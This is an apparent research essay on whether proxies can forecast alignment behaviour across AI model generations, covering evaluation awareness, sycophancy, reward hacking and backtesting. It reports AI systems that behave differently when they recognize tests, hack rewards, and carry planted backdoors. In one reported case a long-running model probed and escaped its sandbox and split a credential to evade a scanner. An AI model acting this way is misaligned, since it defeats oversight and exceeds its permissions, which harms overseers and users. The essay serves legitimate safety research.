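The before and after figures can be compared within each row, but not between most rows. The three Opus rows are the most informative because they come from the same series of tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned testing about a fifth as often as Opus 4.5 but recognized it more often, so someone who looked only at the remarks would have wrongly concluded that recognition had fallen.

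The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably overstates the gain, though. A model shown one conversation at a time can catch more tests just by answering "test" more often, and the published summary doesn't give a false alarm rate. A model that has to choose between two conversations can't raise its score that way, and on that measure the gain was eight percentage points.

The OpenAI increase is the least secure. Li and colleagues found that a poor choice of questions can lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the whole increase. They chose the questions separately for each model to limit this problem. The AUROCs in the table also aren't corrected for the source of the real conversations, which matters because every model they tested rated those involving Claude as the most natural.

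How often a model remarks that it is being tested depends heavily on the test. Sonnet 4.5's rate reached 80% in Anthropic's tests during training, but in the Institute's simulations the model mentioned testing in only 11.4% of interactions. Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned it in those simulations, yet Apollo Research saw so many such remarks in its preliminary tests that it declined to give a formal assessment. Li and colleagues also cite work in which training aimed purely at capability led o3 to start reasoning about oversight. That suggests remarks about testing can increase without any safety training, but it doesn't show how often finished models will make them.

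After the release of Opus 4.6, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that later Opus models would recognize tests better and mention it less. Anthropic has since reported "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Opus 4.8, but this doesn't establish whether he was right. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests that such remarks don't become less frequent with every new model. In automated audits, it puts their rate at 0% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Claude Mythos Preview, although the two models recognized tests with similar accuracy when researchers asked.

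### How recognition can make a newer model look better

Most tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify finished transcripts of the model's work. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations, whether they covered scheming, mathematics or private coding tasks. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations, often because users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It seems to have relied on obvious features of format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

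GPT-5.2 may have noticed fewer tests while working on them than the copy did, because the copy had the whole transcript and was asked a direct question. But the figures show how much information a model has to act on.

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *a* when it takes a conversation for a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't. If it recognizes a share *r* of tests and mistakes a share *f* of real conversations for tests, then

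rate in tests = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

rate in real use = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

bias = rate in real use − rate in tests = (*r* − *f*)(*b* − *a*)

This assumes that tests and real use offer the same opportunities to misbehave. With OpenAI's figures, *r* − *f* is at least 0.935, so the bias is nearly as large as the difference between *b* and *a*. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it classifies a situation as a test, the bias is zero, however many tests it correctly identifies.

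In an invented example, both models misbehave in 1% of the conversations they take for tests and 4% of the others, and both mistake 5% of real conversations for tests.

| Invented figures | Tests recognized | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 2.5% | 3.85% |
| New model | 99% | 1.0% | 3.85% |

The tests suggest that misbehaviour fell by more than half, although nothing changed for users. A forecaster who predicted no change would have been right about real use but scored as wrong.

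This possibility weakens the evidence for any improvement measured only in tests. The fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is better supported because OpenAI also saw it in real traffic. The low rates of reward hacking in some Claude models have no such evidence behind them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned testing in their reward-hacking tasks, but they treat that rate as a lower limit on awareness.

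The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may cheat more when it thinks a task is a simulation, because it expects no real consequences. Tests would then overstate how common reward hacking is.

Researchers still dispute how much a model's behaviour depends on recognizing that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about tests changed how often it acted covertly. They also cite a study of open reasoning models in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Researchers therefore often have a better idea of how many tests a model recognizes than of how much recognition changes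 its behaviour.

### Estimating the bias

One approach is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use and see whether behaviour changes. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. But comparing misbehaviour in these conversations with misbehaviour in traditional tests doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test, because traditional tests also contain harder situations. Running more and less realistic versions of the same situations would be better.

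Developers can also weaken the internal signal associated with tests while the model works on an unchanged task. Anthropic weakened several versions of this signal in Opus 4.6, with unrelated signals as a control. Weakening one version, which contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. Weakening the others had much smaller effects.

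With that signal weakened, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than an unaltered Opus 4.5 but less often than an unaltered Sonnet 4.5. This isn't a fair comparison between generations, because the same treatment might have raised the older models' rates too. To correct the measured change across a transition, researchers would have to weaken the signal in both models.

The increase is also difficult to interpret. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognize attempts at misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, weakening the signal removes a safeguard that would also operate in real use, so the estimated bias is too large.

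The estimate will be too small if researchers weaken the wrong signal. Donnelly and colleagues used their section sign as ground truth to check whether current methods find the right signal. They tried ten linear probes and two newer ways of reading activations, and none reliably predicted which answers would contain the sign. Fitting these methods to the original model, before its extra training, may have reduced their accuracy. Even so, if weakening a signal doesn't change behaviour, that is poor evidence that the tests are unbiased.

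### Scoring the power-law forecast

Chaudhary and colleagues offered their law as a basis for forecasts but didn't predict the behaviour of any particular model. Scoring it on frontier models means assuming that newer models are larger, though their developers don't publish sizes. It also means assuming that a stronger internal signal leads to better answers, which Manek's results give reason to doubt. On those assumptions, the forecast was right for Gemini, OpenAI's models and Opus, but always predicting a rise would have done just as well.

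| Entry | Power law for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Larger models will be better at telling tests from real use |
| Date | September 2025 |
| Registered or reconstructed | Reconstructed for frontier models |
| Direction | Right in 3 of 3 frontier comparisons when researchers asked the models; wrong for remarks about testing from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6; no steady rise in the internal signal in Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2 |
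| Size | None that can be scored |
| Mechanism | Unsettled: later training also strengthens the signal, and the cues models use seem to change with size |

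## How much correct prediction would justify trust

The cases of reward hacking, sycophancy, inverse scaling and evaluation awareness give us nine forecasts to score. Eight are reconstructions, and the ninth, about TruthfulQA, appeared in the original paper, but nobody registered it. Only the third column of the table covers changes from one frontier generation to the next.

| Kind of proxy | Forecast | Correct directions across transitions | Other evidence |
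|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Reward hacking will rise (Pan and colleagues) | 3 of 4 | None scored |
| Model size | Sycophancy will rise (Perez and colleagues) | 1 of 4 | Wrong in all four transitions of a broader audit |
| Model size | Prize tasks will keep getting worse (McKenzie and colleagues) | 1 of 5, all on GPT-4 | Right for 4 of 11 tasks on PaLM |
| Model size | Models will recognize tests better (Chaudhary and colleagues) | 3 of 3 | No steady rise in Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2 |
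| Model size | Size alone won't improve truthfulness dramatically (Lin and colleagues) | Not scored | Unsettled about size, right about training |
| More training on a reward | Hacking will grow with optimization (Gao and colleagues) | None | Right in 5 of 5 same-base comparisons |
| More training on a reward | Sycophancy will grow if approval gets more weight (Sharma and colleagues) | None | Right for one GPT-4o update |
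| More reasoning time | Later models will also do worse when they reason for longer (Gema and colleagues) | None | Untested on the frontier models of 2026 |
| Training on a bad habit | Mild gaming will lead to serious gaming (Denison and colleagues) | None | Right in later training experiments |

### Model size: 8 of 16

Eight of the 16 predictions that can be scored across transitions were right, and all 16 come from comparisons of model size. Leaving out three misses that a developer's fix may explain raises the score to 8 of 13. The predictions were right in 6 of 7 cases for reward hacking and test recognition, but in only 2 of 9 for sycophancy and the prize tasks.

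A more serious weakness is that all 16 forecasts were for a rise in the behaviour or a fall in performance. Someone who ran no experiments and always predicted that things would get worse would have scored the same on all of them. The record therefore can't show whether comparing model sizes helps a forecaster tell which behaviours will rise and which will fall.

The forecasts based on training have no misses, but the evidence is limited. Two of the five same-base comparisons start from the same model, DeepSeek V3, and the GPT-4o update is a single case. The other two kinds of proxy have no record across transitions.

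Nobody appears to have published a record like this for capability-jump proxies. Williams and colleagues came closest, scoring forecasts for three transitions, but they made those forecasts by running the new model itself. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) groups published findings into seven categories, such as sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks, and notes whether things got better or worse as models grew. Five of the seven categories contain findings in both directions, so the list is a useful source of forecasts to score, but Canale doesn't compare them with what later generations did.

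### Changes that no proxy foresaw

A list of scored forecasts leaves out every change that nobody thought to forecast. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described such changes in a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI had given to a limited number of its staff. In one test, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only on Slack. The public benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that barrier, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in it and then posted the results publicly.

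In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured failures like these, and the company paused access to the model.

Pan and colleagues' forecast should not count as predicting this incident, which it only loosely resembles. It would not have led anyone to check whether a model would break out of a sandbox to follow the wrong set of instructions. If we credit a forecast with every later incident that loosely resembles it, we will never record a miss.

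In the second case, which is harmless, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that no drop in test scores drew attention to the change. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports a larger increase after GPT-5.4. According to Rogero's summary, OpenAI had created a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned such creatures happened to score higher. OpenAI then trained new models on answers from the resulting ones, which spread the habit.

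Comparing model sizes would not have revealed this habit or calculator hacking, the third unforeseen change. Counting all three changes as misses lowers the model-size score from 8 of 16 (50%) to 8 of 19 (42%).

That percentage is only illustrative, because there is no natural way to decide what counts as one unforeseen change, and people count only the ones they notice. A forecaster can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand what would count, as Williams and colleagues did when they registered a threshold for new misbehaviour. They also treat the completeness of their list of behaviours as a separate result, alongside direction and size, and a record for proxies should do the same.

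### How many correct predictions are enough?

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts the direction of change in all five transitions. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of doing this by guessing would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if the behaviour rises in 80% of transitions, someone who always predicts a rise would get all five right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

It also helps to ask how low the forecaster's true accuracy could be. If her accuracy is *p*, the chance of *n* correct predictions in a row is *pⁿ*. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For five out of five, the bound is only 55%. Solving for the number of predictions gives

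*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln *p*

which is 13.4 for an accuracy of 80% and 28.4 for 90%. She would therefore need 14 or 29 correct predictions without an error. A few errors raise the requirement considerably:

| Errors | Predictions needed for a lower bound of 80% | Predictions needed for a lower bound of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 |

Even 14 correct predictions would prove little if they all predicted rises in a period when nearly everything rose. The cases where the forecaster disagrees with the always-rise rule are more informative. Suppose she predicts a fall in five transitions, and the behaviour falls in all five. If her method were no better than the rule, she would have a 50% chance of being right in each disagreement, and a 3% chance of being right in all five. The existing record contains no predicted falls, so it can't be used for this test.

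### Why the predictions are not independent

These calculations assume that each prediction succeeds or fails independently, which is seldom true within one transition. If a developer replaces its preference data, for example, the new model may flatter less, invent fewer facts and admit uncertainty more often. A forecaster who expected the developer to keep the old data would be wrong about all three for the same reason.

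Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent observations a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = total ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *m* is the number of behaviours per transition and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. Take four behaviours in each of five transitions, or 20 predictions. The average correlation was 0.107 among the OpenAI evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues studied, which would make the 20 predictions worth about 15. In Bosnjakovic's audit it was about 0.49, which would make them worth about 8. Neither figure is quite the right one, because what matters is whether the forecasts' errors are correlated, and nobody has measured that for proxies.

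Transitions are not fully independent either. The 16 scored predictions cover about 12 transitions, some of which overlap, at only three developers. Developers copy each other's methods, and a model can pick up habits from its predecessor's answers, as happened with the goblins.

Large transitions are also rare, and none of the three that Williams and colleagues studied was large. If four developers each made one large jump a year, and the jumps were unrelated to each other, collecting 14 would take three and a half years and collecting 29 would take more than seven.

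### Backtesting on stronger models

Researchers don't have to wait that long if they backtest, which means hiding known outcomes from a forecasting method and checking whether it predicts them. For proxies, the natural backtest is to build the method on weaker models and test it on stronger ones.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, did this for fine-tuning. They trained 17 models on various combinations of 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour before and after. They tried to predict whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would, for example, make it more deceptive. They built their forecasting method on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets they had not used to build it.

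In this method, a language model reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour usually emerges and how often the model already shows it. The method scored an AUROC of 0.801, while frontier models asked the question directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

For proxies, the most important comparison is with two methods that relied on how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. One gave these results to a language model to make the forecast, and the other predicted whatever had happened to most of the weaker models. Even with these results, both did worse than the method that read the data. This fits the evidence on reward hacking, where training was a better guide than capability.

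The test's 426 cases come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, with about 16 kinds of misbehaviour in each. Chen and colleagues calculated their error range by resampling the cases as though they were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The jump in capability was also modest. The best of the weaker models scored 23 on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, and the five stronger ones scored between about 24 and 37.

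Their experiments also covered only supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples and used multiple-choice questions to measure the result. A transition between frontier models involves far more training, much of it by reinforcement learning. A backtest can also make a method look more accurate than it is if its designers already know the outcomes and keep adjusting the method to fit them. The best protection is to hold back some models until the design is final, as Chen and colleagues did.

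### Using open-weight families

Models with public parameters offer another way to enlarge the record, because anyone can train several sizes by the same recipe and hold back the largest as a test. Canale's study shows what a registered version might look like. Canale measured how much training it took to bring a fault below a fixed rate in Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and modelled the amount as

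training needed = *aN*^α

where *N* is the number of parameters. If α is below 1, the training needed grows more slowly than the model. Canale found an α of −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky attitudes that the models stated. For sycophancy it was 0.89, too uncertain to classify. The study also planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Between 128 and 256 examples removed it when the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived ordinary safety training at four of the five sizes.

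Canale also proves that forecasts from small models can be too optimistic when several problems grow at different rates. As an invented example, suppose the training needed is 10*N*^0.5 + 0.1*N*^1.5, with *N* in billions of parameters. The first term dominates in small models and the second in large ones. Extending a power law through the values at 1 and 10 billion parameters would predict about 413 units at 1 trillion, but the true value is about 3,479. The proof assumes that each term keeps the same growth rate, but the U-shaped curves in inverse scaling show that real trends can change direction.

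Model size may also be the wrong variable altogether. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause broad misbehaviour. They scored each model's susceptibility from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. A rough check gives a rank correlation of −0.12. The Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters scored almost the same, 0.217 and 0.220.

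Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might change the order. Their training method could reach only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may explain why it scored lowest. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points of general capability, which may account for some of its high score. Still, the range of scores is wide enough that a proxy built on one model could give a very different forecast from the same proxy built on another. Anyone using induced-misalignment models should repeat the experiment in several model families.

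The fine-tuning can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that such a model should meet three criteria:

- It shows the intended behaviour when it should, and not when the trigger is absent.
- It keeps the original model's knowledge and ability to hold a conversation.
- Its reasoning and internal activations look natural compared with the original's.

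Across 80 existing models, scores for natural reasoning averaged less than half of the original model's. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did less damage. Wang and colleagues wrote the criteria for testing interpretability tools, which are used to work out what is happening inside a model. But the second criterion matters even more for a proxy, because an experiment meant to help us learn about a more capable model is of little use if it makes the model less capable.

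### A standard from medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when an outcome takes years to observe. They may measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of deaths from heart disease. To validate a surrogate, they have to show across many trials that treatments which improve the reading more also improve survival more. It is not enough to show that patients with better readings tend to live longer.

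In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that improved a surrogate measure, the frequency of irregular heartbeats, increased deaths. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats. The trial compared the drugs with a placebo only in patients whose irregular heartbeats a drug had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

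For proxies, a transition between model generations is the equivalent of a trial. A researcher would plot the change the proxy predicted for each transition against the actual change, to check whether larger predicted changes went with larger real ones. A high correlation between scores at a single point in time is like the correlation within patients. Williams and colleagues' forecasts, for example, correlated strongly with the real rates but didn't beat persistence overall.

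Chen and colleagues offer a case closer to the medical one. They used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a training set, and the resulting models misbehaved less on multiple-choice questions. But in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance, so the multiple-choice score may be a poor surrogate for behaviour in conversation.

Validating a proxy should require more evidence than validating a surrogate in a drug trial, even though far less is available. Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random, but a transition between model generations has no control group. Human hearts also work in much the same way from one trial to the next, while developers change the models, the training and sometimes the behaviour itself in response to a forecast. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which is not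 a concern when measuring a patient's heartbeat.

### What each use requires

The track record needed to trust a forecast depends on how the forecast will be used. The thresholds in this table are a proposal, and a developer facing more serious risks should raise them.

| Use | Record required | Does any proxy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test next | One careful experiment and a plausible mechanism | Yes, most of them |
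| Deciding what to monitor most closely | Better directional accuracy than always predicting a rise, at several developers, with some predicted falls | No; the effect of training on reward hacking comes closest |
| Estimating how often users will meet a fault | Registered rates that beat persistence across several transitions | No |
| Supporting a release decision | At least 14 independent registered directions without an error, or 22 with one; predicted changes that track real ones across transitions; a count of unforeseen changes | No |

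The first use requires so little because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. Suppose missing a rise in misbehaviour is 20 times as bad as running a test. Testing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a rise exceeds 5%, and even a weak experiment can raise the estimated chance above that level.

A reassuring forecast has to meet a much higher standard. To justify skipping the same test, a forecaster would have to show that the behaviour rises less than 5% of the time when she predicts that it won't. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 59 independent reassuring forecasts, all of them correct. Every scored forecast from model size predicted a rise, so the record contains no correct reassuring forecasts.

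OpenAI says that Deployment Simulation has already informed some of its release decisions, but warns that occasional large errors make the method less trustworthy for this purpose. If the simulation predicts a big rise, OpenAI can't be sure whether the rise is real or caused by a flaw in the replay. A proxy has a further disadvantage, because its users haven't seen the new model.

Even when a proxy has an excellent record, developers should therefore rely on it only for decisions they can reverse. OpenAI did this with its long-running model after the failures. It built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them, and then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that the model behaved more safely in use as it improved on the new tests, and that no serious circumvention occurred in the first several weeks. The trial was short, but an error in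 the forecast would have affected few users.

### Would any record cover a much larger jump?

A critic can accept all of this and still object that correct predictions about modest jumps don't show that predictions about a very large one will hold. If Soares is right about a sharp left turn, every earlier transition could go as predicted and the next could still be a disaster.

No record can rule that out. But researchers can measure how quickly forecasts get worse by skipping generations in a backtest. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are 21.2 points apart on Epoch AI's index, 1.5 times the gap between GPT-4o and o1. A forecaster could use only what was known about GPT-4o and earlier models to predict the behaviour of o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 in turn. If her errors grow steadily with distance, she can give wider ranges for larger jumps. If they suddenly grow much larger beyond a certain distance, she has found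 a limit on how far ahead she should forecast.

The record can also rule out proxies. A method that can't predict the direction of change across a few points on the index shouldn't be trusted across fifty. Passing that test doesn't show that a method would work for the larger jump, but the test does narrow the choice of methods.

Developers can weaken the objection by taking smaller steps. They could save versions of a model during training, test each one, and forecast only the next, so that no forecast goes much further than earlier tests support. This works only if capability grows gradually enough to leave time for testing and the developer is willing to stop when a forecast fails.

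A jump can also be large in ways that a capability index doesn't measure. Much of what went wrong with OpenAI's long-running model came from its persistence, which gave it more chances to find a way around each restriction. A developer that gives a model far more time, new tools or wider access should treat the change as a large jump, even if the model's general capability has barely changed.
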